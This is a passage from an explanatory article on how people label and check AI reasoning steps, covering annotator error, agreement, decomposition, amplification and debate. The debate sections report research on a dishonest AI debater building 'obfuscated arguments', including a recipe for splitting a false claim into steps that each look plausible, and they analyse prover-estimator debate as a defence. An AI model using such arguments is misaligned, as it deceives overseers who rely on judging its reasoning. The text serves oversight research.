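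To separate the format from the correctness of the answer, Lim and colleagues used 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. They then put one error into each of 42 solutions to nine of these problems. For the factual questions, they could insert errors cleanly into only two of the six formats. A comparison across all the problems therefore mixes the effect of the format with the effect of the subject, so they also report each subject separately.

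Their result suggests that an interface should not be chosen by asking annotators which one they like. A pilot should count the errors annotators find and the correct steps they wrongly reject. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) provides another useful measure. Participants gave feedback at the step where they saw an error, and the researchers recorded how often this feedback led the model to a correct answer, which tests whether the participant's diagnosis was useful.

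These experiments resemble step labelling but leave out much of what makes it difficult. The errors were inserted into short solutions, averaging fewer than four steps in Lim and colleagues' study, and may be easier to find than a strong model's own mistakes. *ReTrace* (2025) used traces from reasoning models, but each participant saw only three, and the questions were mainly about the model's strategy, checks and redundant steps, along with a judgement of the final answer. In a labelling project, annotators must judge every step, and they may do the work for weeks and grow tired or careless.

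The order of the work is also largely untested. Most of Zhou and colleagues' interactive formats revealed one step at a time, but always together with colours and a summary, so the gain can't be credited to any one feature. Showing one step at a time might stop annotators from skimming, or it might prevent them from seeing that a later step corrects an earlier one. It is also unclear whether annotators should label several solutions to the same problem in a row. They would only have to understand the problem once, but they might start to judge each solution by the one before it.

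### What the interface records

Software settings can change the labels even if every annotator makes the same judgements. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, a documentation page for the annotation tool Potato, describes two modes. In the default mode, the annotator clicks the first wrong step, and the program marks all earlier steps correct and all later ones incorrect. One click on the seventh step of the class-average solution produces 14 labels. In the other mode, the annotator rates each step separately.

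The default setting labels every step before the error "correct", whether or not the annotator checked it. This is much faster, but it can make the dataset look more thorough than it is. A developer whose solutions often recover from mistakes has to change the setting before annotation starts.

Rating steps separately creates a different problem, because annotators may skip some. By default, Potato stores a skipped step as 0. If the developer turns on neutral ratings, 0 means neutral and Potato stores a skipped step as an empty value. If a team turned on neutral ratings halfway through a project and then combined its files, its reward model would learn to treat every step skipped in the first half as neutral.

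## Annotators' errors along the chain and how to catch them

Annotators sometimes misjudge a step, so labels can be wrong even when the software records every click correctly. The longer the solution, the more likely they are to misjudge at least one step, just as the model is more likely to make at least one mistake.

### How the errors add up

An annotator looking for the first error can mark a correct step as wrong, which is a false alarm, or pass the step that contains the error. Let f be the chance of a false alarm on each correct step, and d the chance of detecting the first error on reaching it. If the judgements are independent, the annotator correctly marks a first error at step k with probability

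(1 − f)^(k−1) · d

because the annotator has to pass k − 1 correct steps before reaching the wrong one. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use the same product to turn a reward model's step scores into a probability for each possible position of the first error.

Suppose an annotator wrongly flags 2% of correct steps (f) and catches 80% of errors (d). If the first error is at step 10, the annotator marks it correctly with probability 0.98^9 · 0.8, or 67%. The failures divide almost equally between stopping too early and missing the error. A flawless 20-step solution passes with probability 0.98^20, also 67%. Halving f would raise this pass rate to 82%, but raising d would not change it.

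False alarms do more damage as models improve. If 90% of a model's 20-step solutions have no errors and the rest have their first error at step 10, only about one in six of this annotator's marks will be on a real first error.

Tyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used language models from 2023 as judges. The models passed fewer flawless solutions when they judged each step separately than when they judged the whole solution at once. The researchers suspect that every extra judgement gave the model another chance to report a mistake.

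Having three independent annotators judge every step and taking the majority vote can remove many of these errors. A false alarm then requires at least two of them to misread the same step, which happens with probability 3f²(1 − f) + f³, or about 0.12%. The chance of detecting the error rises to 3d²(1 − d) + d³, or 89.6%.

In many projects, though, annotators stop at the first step they mark. The three can then vote only on where the first error is, and much of the gain disappears:

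| | One annotator | Three, vote on the position | Three, vote on every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at step 10 marked correctly | 67% | 74% | 89% |
| Flawless 20-step solution passed | 67% | 74% | 98% |

An annotator who wrongly flags step 4 and stops there gives no opinion on step 10. The other two annotators have already accepted step 4 by moving past it, so the software can ask the outvoted annotator to continue from step 5. This gives the same result as a vote on every step with little extra reading, provided the request doesn't make the annotator more hesitant.

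### Mistakes that annotators share

The calculation for three annotators assumes that their mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that half of each annotator's errors are ones everybody makes, so that all three raise a false alarm on the same 1% of correct steps and miss the same 10% of first errors. Their other mistakes are independent, and each annotator still flags 2% of correct steps and catches 80% of first errors overall. A vote on every step now finds the error at step 10 only 79% of the time and passes 81% of flawless solutions. Adding more annotators can't raise either figure above about 82%.

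Three annotators who made all the same mistakes would agree on every label but be no more accurate than one. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when annotators share a source of error, such as an ambiguous instruction or a faulty reference answer like those Yeadon and colleagues found in their physics study.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for shared mistakes while building *ProcessBench*, a test of how well models find the first error in a solution. They collected solutions from 12 open models to mathematics problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. Three experts with doctoral-level training marked the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same label. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed.

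In under 1% of cases, most of them olympiad problems, the experts agreed that a solution was correct although its final answer was wrong. This figure probably understates how often experts miss errors, because they could see the right answer and so usually knew there was a mistake. The check also can't detect cases where three experts agree on the wrong step, or where they all miss an error in a solution with a right answer.

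The agreement figures are another sign that the experts' mistakes were not independent. Suppose each expert gives the eventual label with the same probability p on every solution. The first three experts then agree on that label with probability p³, a fourth settles it with probability 3p³(1 − p), and a fifth with probability 6p³(1 − p)². Among the flawed solutions that the researchers kept for the hardest problems, the shares were 47.8%, 25.6% and 26.6%. The first two shares imply a p of about 0.82, but with that p a fifth expert would have been needed only about a third as often as in the data. Disagreement is evidently concentrated in particular solutions, and adding annotators helps least with those.

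### Measured agreement

The experts agreed less often as the problems became harder. In this table, the columns for flawed and flawless solutions show how often the first three experts in *ProcessBench* agreed at once. The last column shows how many of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step:

| Source of problems | Agreement on flawed solutions | Agreement on flawless solutions | Share of right answers with a wrong step |
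|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Experts disagree more about flawed solutions partly because two experts who both see a mistake may still place it at different steps. The table leaves out the discarded solutions. When those are included, the first three experts agreed immediately on a little under half of everything they labelled, even though they had reference solutions.

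The agreement rates provide a rough check on the 2% and 80% used above. If mistakes were independent and the agreed label always right, three experts would all pass a flawless solution of n steps with probability (1 − f)^(3n). Under these assumptions, the flawless solutions imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% per step on GSM8K and 1% on Omni-MATH, and the flawed ones imply detection rates of about 88% and 80%. The real rates are probably worse, since the calculation omits the solutions that gave annotators the most trouble.

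Three studies from 2026 measured agreement outside mathematics. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Correctness*, had three experts judge whether a model's reasoning about code was correct. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, had physicians label steps in medical reasoning, in which language models had planted errors. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, had three annotators find the first error in solutions to science and logic problems. Their results appear here beside the older ones:

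| Study | What annotators decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues | first mistake in a simple task | alpha 0.979 (sorting words), 0.984 (arithmetic), 0.996 (logical deduction), 0.998 (shuffled objects) |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | whole chain right or wrong | kappa 0.91 (summarising code), 0.95 (finding bugs) |
| Uesato and colleagues, training set | first wrong step | 92%, kappa 0.915 |
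| Uesato and colleagues, right answers | whole solution right or wrong | 87%, kappa 0.34 |
| Zheng, Wang and colleagues | each step right or wrong | 84.7%, kappa 0.69 |
| Sun and colleagues | first error | all three agree on 72.0% to 92.1%, depending on the subject |

Ranking the studies by these numbers would be a mistake, because kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), and chance agreement depends heavily on the task. Annotators saw few errors in the solutions with right answers. Two people who each marked 11% of these solutions at random would agree about 80% of the time, so observed agreement of 87% yields a kappa of only 0.34. The physicians agreed slightly less often, but wrong steps were common in their material, so chance agreement was only about 51% and their kappa was twice as high. When annotators choose among many possible positions for the first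 error, chance agreement is only about 6%, so kappa is only slightly lower than observed agreement.

The studies also measured agreement at different stages. Li, Chen and colleagues measured it before the experts discussed their differences, while Sun and colleagues present theirs as a result of the discussion. Uesato and colleagues measured it after removing the annotators who disagreed most. When annotators judge only the whole chain, their agreement doesn't show whether they agree on where the error is.

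Two annotators can agree on most solutions and still leave the error rate almost unknown. Two annotators checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from one of Uesato and colleagues' models, which was trained first to imitate human solutions and then on final answers. Each annotator found a wrong step in 3.7% of the solutions on average. Both found an error in 0.5% and at least one did in 6.9%, so they agreed on about one of the 14 solutions that either had marked. The solutions had about six steps each, so wrongly marking 0.6% of correct steps would produce nearly the whole 3.7% even if every solution were flawless.

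Some of the marks in that study were false alarms. Uesato and colleagues printed five solutions from another model, chosen at random from those with a right answer but a marked error. They would have passed one of the five, in which the annotator had marked a blank line before the final answer as the mistake.

### Entry tests and gold questions

Lightman and colleagues screened annotators before the second phase of PRM800K with 30 gold questions. For each question, researchers had marked the steps that an annotator could reasonably call wrong, and candidates had to agree with these labels at least 75% of the time to be admitted. Uesato and colleagues used four solutions for which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. Candidates had to get three of the four right, and 21 of 91 did.

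The 30-question test excludes many more weak annotators than the four-question test, and slightly fewer good ones. Someone who places the first error correctly 67% of the time would pass the 30-question test about 17% of the time and the four-question test 59% of the time. Someone who is right 85% of the time would pass the 30-question test 93% of the time and the four-question test 89% of the time.

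Uesato and colleagues later removed four of their 21 annotators, who agreed with others on fewer than 75% of the solutions that two people had labelled. The researchers inspected the disagreements and found that these four had usually made the mistake. Removing them meant losing 21% of the training labels, which a longer entry test could have prevented.

An entry test can't detect people who become careless later, so in each of the ten rounds of labelling, Lightman and colleagues mixed 10 to 20 gold questions at random into the ordinary work. They removed annotators whose labelling quality fell too far and used the common mistakes to prepare teaching material for the others.

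One round of 15 gold questions gives only a rough measure of an annotator's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 80%, the score has a margin of error of about ±20 points. It is safer to combine several rounds and look at the actual mistakes before removing anyone.

The choice of gold questions matters as much as their number. Questions on which every researcher agrees test whether annotators catch clear errors, so annotators who score well may still miss subtle ones. Lightman and colleagues partly avoided this problem by accepting any step that an annotator could reasonably mark. The gold set should also include long flawless solutions, where each step is another chance for a false alarm. If every solution contains an early error, an annotator who is too suspicious can still score well.

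### Second opinions

Gold questions cover only material that the researchers have already labelled. To check annotators' work on the rest, researchers have two people label some of the same solutions. Uesato and colleagues did this for 20% of their training problems. A disagreement shows that at least one person is wrong but not which one, so someone has to settle it. For their validation set of 162 solutions, which they used to choose and compare reward models, they had every solution labelled twice and reviewed the disagreements themselves.

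The time this takes explains why they didn't do it everywhere. At 12 minutes per label, the 400 hours in the earlier budget cover about 1,667 solutions if a fifth of them get a second label, or 667 if each gets three. The procedure in *ProcessBench* takes even longer. If every discarded solution took five labels, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues needed between five and six labels for each solution they kept, and the same budget would produce about 355. The extra labeling can be worthwhile for a test set, where a wrong label causes a correct verifier to be scored as wrong. For training data, a project will usually do better with more solutions, single labels and a check on a random sample.

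A cheaper way to get a second opinion is to have one person check another's label. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), 14 faculty members and graduate students labelled responses this way, taking about six minutes per response. The researchers removed only 3.8% of cases for ambiguity or for errors outside their criteria. On a sample of 210 responses, three annotators matched the labels with an average F1 of 95.7. These were yes-or-no judgements on whole responses, so the result doesn't carry over to locating a first error.

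Checking works well against false alarms, because the checker looks at the step that the first person marked. It is weaker against missed errors. In the class-average solution, suppose the first annotator overlooks the false rewriting and marks the line that gives the total as 2500. The checker works out that the total should be 2520 and confirms that the line is wrong, although the label belongs on the earlier rewriting. A checker who knows the first person's answer may also search less thoroughly, and their agreement is weak evidence of how two people would have judged independently.

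Zheng, Wang and colleagues combined the two methods. In 98.6% of their review records, one physician labelled the chain and another checked it. A further physician then labelled 1,000 of the 14,982 candidates without seeing the earlier labels, and the kappa of 0.69 comes from this subset. The subset contained only chains based on expert-written reasoning, so agreement on the machine-written chains is unknown.

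The physicians' review improved the labels as training data. A reward model trained on the reviewed labels detected 76.7% of wrong steps and raised a false alarm in 2.1% of flawless chains. With the unreviewed labels, the figures were 70.1% and 5.6%. Physicians had also reviewed the test labels, so part of the gain may come from the model learning the reviewers' conventions.

When independent annotators disagree, they can discuss the case. Li, Chen and colleagues needed such discussions for about six of 139 chains on summarising code and nine of 252 on finding bugs. If a dispute came from an unclear guideline, they rewrote the guideline and had the experts label the affected chains again.

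Sun and colleagues used a more formal procedure. Each of the three annotators marked the position of the error and gave a reason. If they disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons, and could accept them or write a rebuttal. In a second round, they read the rebuttals and decided whether to change their own labels. Two matching labels out of three were enough to keep the solution.

When annotators discuss their reasons, they can correct a plain oversight, such as a condition in the question that one of them missed. But a hesitant annotator who was right may also give way to a confident one who was wrong. Projects should therefore store the first labels before any discussion begins, so that it is possible to measure later how much the annotators agreed on their own and how often the discussion changed a label for the worse.

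### Disputed cases

Some disagreements remain after the final round, and most projects then delete the solution. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions, and Sun and colleagues about 15%. The first group required three matching labels without discussion, while the second accepted two after a discussion, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the second group had clearer material. Zheng, Wang and colleagues dropped 1,600 candidates because a vote of three language models did not support the physicians' corrections.

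Discarding disputed solutions leaves labels that are easier to trust, but the remaining solutions are also easier to judge. In *ProcessBench*, the experts disagreed most about flawed solutions to hard problems, so most of the discarded solutions probably came from that group. Suppose a verifier is right on 80% of clear cases and 50% of disputed ones. If 30% of cases are disputed, its accuracy on the model's real output is 71%, but it will score 80% on a test set without them. Discarding disputed solutions also changes the mix of flawed and flawless ones, so the share of flawed solutions in the remaining set is no longer a reliable estimate of the model's error rate.

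The reason for a dispute also disappears. If one annotator slipped, the label needs correcting. If the instructions don't cover the case, they need a new rule, and if the step is really open to two readings, it may be best to keep both labels. In the class-average solution, two annotators might mark the false rewriting at step 7 while a third marks the needless plan at step 6. Storing "7, 7, 6" with the reasons preserves both the likelier first error, at step 7, and a careful annotator's concern about step 6.

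Projects can record ambiguity and disagreement at several points. The neutral label in PRM800K let annotators record ambiguity as they worked. Zheng, Wang and colleagues released the physicians' first labels, the later corrections and the reasons for each deletion, so other researchers can apply a different rule or study where clinicians disagree. A test set could also keep disputed cases separate, to show how a verifier behaves where experts differ without affecting its score on the clear cases.

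### Scoring the search for first errors

The usual score for this task comes from *ProcessBench*. Let A be the share of flawed solutions in which a verifier names exactly the right step, and B the share of flawless solutions that it passes. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2AB / (A + B)

F1 here combines two accuracies, each measured on a different group of solutions. The name is confusing because F1 usually combines precision (the share of reported errors that are real) with recall (the share of real errors that are reported). The annotator with 67% on both accuracies gets an F1 of 67, and the vote of three on every step, with 89% and 98%, gets 93.

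The harmonic mean is low whenever either accuracy is low. A verifier that passes every solution has a B of 100% and an A of 0%, so it scores 0, where an ordinary average would give it 50. One that always reports an error also scores 0, however many of the solutions are flawed, whereas the same strategy could earn credit in the interface experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

Gan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues still used the score in 2026. To apply it to a reward model, they take the first step whose reward falls below a threshold as the predicted error. Gan and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5. For some models, Sun and colleagues instead chose the threshold that did best on 40 labelled solutions from each subject, and left those solutions out of the test. Scores from the two methods aren't strictly comparable, since tuning the threshold can help a model whose rewards run too high or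 too low.

A single score still hides the kind of mistake a verifier makes. A verifier with an A of 60% and a B of 90% scores 72, the same as one with 72% on both. Sun and colleagues found that general language models tended to report too many errors, while process reward models tended to overlook them, so publishing both accuracies is worthwhile. The equal weighting may also not suit the intended use. If nine solutions in ten are flawless, false alarms will cause far more trouble than their weight in the score reflects.

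The score also gives no credit for near misses. On material like the physics solutions, where annotators often differed by a single step, a verifier can lose many points for marking a step next to the labelled one, even though another expert might have chosen the same step.

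## Splitting a judgement that is too large for one person

Votes and gold questions help only if each annotator can take in the whole output. An olympiad proof that takes 90 minutes to grade is still manageable, but a summary of a novel is much harder to judge because the annotator has to read the novel first. Decomposition divides such a task into parts that one person can judge, then combines the answers. It goes further than dividing a solution into steps, where the annotator can still see every earlier line. With decomposition, each person may see only a small part and has to rely on other people or a model for the rest.

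### Summarising a book in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise whole novels. Their annotators took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarise it.

A program first cut each book into about 200 passages, where possible at chapter ends or other natural breaks. A model summarised each passage. The program then joined groups of these summaries, the model summarised each group, and the process continued until one summary remained. A typical book had four levels:

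| Level | What the model summarises | Longest summary allowed | Tasks per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | about 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 192 tokens | about 20 |
| 2 | up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 384 tokens | about 3 |
| 3 | the summaries from level 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also received as many summaries of the earlier text as fit within its 2,048-token limit.

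At every level, annotators compared two summaries of the same input and chose the better one. They looked for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points. At higher levels they also considered whether the summary described larger developments instead of listing events. A longer summary can include more, so they judged how well each one used its length. They checked each summary only against its direct input, which above level 0 was other summaries rather than the book itself.

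The model first learned to imitate summaries written by annotators. A reward model then learned from the comparisons to score summaries, so that the difference between two scores predicted the log odds of an annotator preferring the first. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then trained the summarising model on these scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained by imitation. Each summary was a separate episode, so the reward for a passage summary did not depend on the quality of the final summary. Uesato and colleagues likewise treated each step of a solution as a separate episode.

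Wu and colleagues started with the first few passages of each book, because a higher-level task is pointless until the summaries below it are readable. They then added the first level-1 task, and later the whole tree.

Annotators spent about 2.5 minutes reading each passage and 1.5 minutes on a comparison. At that rate, judging all of the roughly 224 tasks for one book would take about 15 hours, slightly longer than reading and summarising the book. Decomposition saves time only because people judge a sample of the tasks and a model trained on their judgements does the others. Wu and colleagues estimate that, without splitting, annotators could have summarised at most 2,000 books in the time needed to produce 100,000 labels.

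### How errors and omissions reach the top

Wu and colleagues tested the final summaries on 40 popular books from 2020. Two annotators read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the models' from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries in any of the separate tasks.

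Some of this drop occurs because losses compound across rounds. If an important plot point has a 90% chance of surviving each round of summarising, it has a 66% chance of surviving all four. Once it is dropped, later rounds can't restore it, and an annotator at level 2 can't notice the omission because the plot point is missing from the input too.

False statements pass up to higher levels in the same way. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model was given only the passage containing the request, and summarised it as a request for "her hand in marriage". An annotator with the same passage might well accept that. The proposal is then part of the input at the next level, and a good summary would keep it because a proposal is an important event. In effect, Wu and colleagues' annotators judged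 each summary against its own input, so an inherited error never counted against the summary that repeated it.

Trivial details can also end up in the final summary. One model's best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentions that he "introduces Laura", who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is. Other information is left out because it never seems important in any single passage. A clue in a mystery may matter only 200 pages later, and resentment may build slowly through details that are each too small to include.

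Bad summaries also made the labels less reliable, as annotators agreed with each other less when they found the input less coherent. This may be one reason training on the whole tree did no better than training on the first part of it. The last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation for the drop and couldn't rule out a bug.

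They suggest letting annotators consult the original text when a lower-level summary is confusing or contradictory. This was difficult in 2021 because the models could only read short inputs. Many current models can read a whole novel at once, so splitting the task now matters mainly for the human judge. Access to the text would probably help with the marriage proposal, which should look odd beside later events. It would help less with omissions, since nothing prompts the annotator to look for them.

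### Amplification

Wu and colleagues were applying an older idea. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification and tested it on algorithmic tasks. The method builds a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones, for cases where people can't judge the hard problem directly.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version. In the procedure Amp(M), a person answers a question with access to a model M. Developers train M to imitate these answers, then repeat the process with the improved model.

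Suppose a person can combine ten answers at a time. If a model can answer small questions, the person can use its answers to answer a larger question made up of ten small ones. Once the model has learned to answer these larger questions alone, the person can combine ten of its new answers, which together cover 100 small questions. After four rounds, a single answer covers 10,000 small questions, although nobody has looked at more than ten answers at once. But if the model learns a mistake in the first round, every later round can build on it.

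The book project simplified this by training on the smallest tasks first and using a fixed program to divide the text. A novel can always be cut into passages, but a research question or a legal argument has no obvious divisions. Wu and colleagues leave open which tasks can be split usefully.

### Judging one step without seeing the others

The research organisation Ought tested whether people could judge an argument together if each of them saw only one step. Its report, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), describes this experiment in factored cognition, which means dividing a piece of thinking among people who each have little context.

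An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then defended the claim with subclaims, each supported by short quotes. A second expert added quotes that might undermine each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged whether the quotes supported a subclaim. Others assumed that the subclaims were true and judged whether the main claim followed.

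At least four people judged each step. The claim passed only if every step did, so one weak step was enough to reject it. Ought also had people judge the bare claim, and the claim with quotes but no subclaims. The results below use the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true:

| What the argument included | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
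|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges rejected nearly all the false claims, but also more than half of the true ones. Adding subclaims made almost no difference. Ought chose the settings separately for each row after seeing the data, and the full arguments did worse with other settings. Under a rule that passed a step if its median estimate was above 75%, accuracy fell to 55%, barely better than calling every claim false.

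This fragility arose because judges often gave very different estimates for the same step. Using the lowest estimate means one sceptic can cause a true claim to be rejected, while using the median means several careless judges can cause a false one to be accepted.

Missing context caused some of the errors. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers but referred to immature adults. Other parts of the review made this clear, such as a mention that one was a college graduate. The second expert had only about 200 characters for a rebuttal and couldn't fit in this scattered evidence.

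Judges also missed gaps in arguments. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was excited because of the political statement. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic approach to history. It is hard to show with a quote that something is missing, so Ought recommended letting the expert write rebuttals in their own words.

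The experiment was small, and its conditions favoured splitting. The same expert wrote both the claim and its defence, and was told to choose claims that suited a two-level argument. The results are weak evidence that isolated judges can find faulty steps, and stronger evidence that splitting a text doesn't automatically produce simple questions.

### Guarding against a bad early stage

Crowdsourcing researchers had already faced a similar problem with cheap, uneven work from strangers. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010), in *Soylent*, built a word-processing tool that sent parts of a document to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to shorten, proofread or edit. To improve the quality of the work, they introduced a procedure called Find-Fix-Verify:

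1. Several workers independently mark passages that need attention, and only passages that more than one of them marks go forward.
2. Other workers propose changes to those passages.
3. A third group reviews the proposals and removes the bad ones.

Separating the three stages stops a careless worker from choosing an easy passage, editing it badly and approving the result. According to *Reflection on “Soylent”*, a student's summary of the work, the tool cut texts to 78–90% of their original length and caught 67% of spelling and grammar errors. These figures describe the whole tool, so they don't show how much the three stages contributed.

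In the class-average example, one group would mark suspicious lines, a second would correct them, and a third would check the corrections. If only one person in the first group noticed the false rewriting at step 7, that step would never reach the other groups. The later stages protect against bad corrections but can't recover an error that the first stage missed. To find rare errors, it therefore makes sense to put the most people in the first stage and send some unmarked passages forward as a check.

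Developers have since built similar workflows from model calls, with each call doing one part of a task. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) examined the parallel through three case studies. Model calls are cheap and fast, so developers can try designs that would have been too slow or expensive with people. But model chains needed more help with designing the parts and checking the results, partly because random variation between a model's outputs is not the same as diversity between people, who may have different blind spots. Five samples from one model may all contain the same mistake, and a vote among them then gives false confidence, as it does with annotators who share their errors.

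### One wrong step in a hundred

A more basic objection is that splitting a judgement can fail even when every judge is careful. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and break the disputed claim into smaller ones until a human judge can settle one of them. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error.

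Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is wrong. If nothing indicates which one, a judge who sees a single step should give it a 99% chance of being right. Ought's rule of rejecting a claim for its weakest step would then accept the argument at any threshold below 99%, even though the argument is certain to fail.

Spot checks don't help much. If a 100-step argument contains one error, checking ten random steps finds it 10% of the time, and a 50% chance of finding it takes 50 checks, even if every check is perfect. An annotator who checks all 100 steps, flags 2% of correct steps and catches 80% of errors would raise about two false alarms on average, so fewer than a third of the flagged steps would be the actual error.

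An honest argument of 100 correct steps, whose author is 99% sure of each, looks the same to the judge. Every step again seems 99% likely, one side considers the argument sound, and the other insists that it contains an error somewhere. If the doubts about the honest steps are independent, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that all the steps are right, whereas the chance for the obfuscated argument is zero. The two arguments differ in how the doubts about their steps are related, which nobody can see by looking at one step at a time.

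Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number that a quick test shows to be composite but that nobody has factored. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime can pick a number X and argue that it has no prime factors below X and none above. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably say which would be well on the way to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano consider this example too artificial to be a real threat because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different, whereas the physics arguments were harder to tell apart.

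They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true and makes two claims:

- A is true
- if A is true, then F is true

A debater can defend a false claim F by choosing an uncertain statement A and claiming both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, namely the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can split each claim again with another uncertain statement, leaving four claims that each have a 25% chance of being the false one. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, each more than 99% likely to be true. In an ordinary-language debate, the statements should also relate to the question and sound like ones an honest debater would make.

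Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless it has many flaws. The same problem arises in amplification, where a model could divide a question into parts that it can't answer reliably. In the book project, the model couldn't do this deliberately because a fixed program divided the text.

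It is still uncertain how often such arguments would arise in practice. In a 2025 discussion, Barnes thought it plausible that her recipe would not work for every claim. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the error. One model, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. A debate goes as follows:

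1. The prover divides its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and declares its probability too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover divides that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats.
5. At the end, a person judges one small claim.

The prover gains if the estimate was wrong in the direction the prover named and loses if it was wrong in the other direction. The gain or loss is proportional to the size of the error, and later rounds count for more. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

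In a simplified version of the 100-step argument, the estimator gives every step 99% and a person judges whichever step the prover picks. A prover who doesn't know where the error is might declare the estimate too low. It gains 0.01 in 99% of cases and loses 0.99 in the other 1%, so its average gain is

0.99 · 0.01 − 0.01 · 0.99 = 0

Declaring the estimate too high also earns zero on average, so the prover gains nothing from the obfuscated argument, even though nobody has found the error. If all 100 steps are true and the prover knows it, declaring the estimate too low earns 0.01 every time.

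The protocol's main weakness is that this gain is very small. An estimator can reject a true conclusion completely by claiming that exactly one unknown step is wrong, while being only one percentage point off on each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a true argument to be stable. If each subclaim's chance of being wrong is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ·ε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

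An argument that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100. Now suppose someone argues that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. At a depth of two, this is 1/64 for the drug claim, but only one millionth for the argument with a ρ of 100. Training could easily miss such a small reward, so the guarantee helps little with a long proof in which a single wrong step invalidates the conclusion.

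The result depends on other assumptions too:

- The prover must be able to answer correctly every subclaim that its honest argument raises.
- The final human judgement must be right.
- Each claim must have few subclaims, because the estimator's work grows with 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten.
- The two models must have similar knowledge and ability. In the online discussion, Irving accepted that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

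The protocol needs stability only to accept true answers. An unstable argument loses whether it is true or false, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good arguments. This is safer than accepting bad ones, but it could exclude many of the difficult questions people want help with.

An earlier version of the theory had an error in how its main theorem defined stability, which the July 2026 revision corrects. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) introduced the idea to a wider audience in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, where they called designing a working training setup the biggest empirical question. Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that it didn't solve her original examples and shouldn't much change anyone's view of the problem. Irving agreed, and added that later experiments on supervising AI systems had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation.

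Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims that people judge at the end. If five independent checks are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time, while an argument that needs five such steps to all be right holds only 33% of the time. A developer who can ask a model for more support should therefore ask for a second derivation or a separate source before a longer proof. Someone still has to confirm that the checks are independent, since two derivations that use the same wrong figure count as one check.

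### When splitting helps

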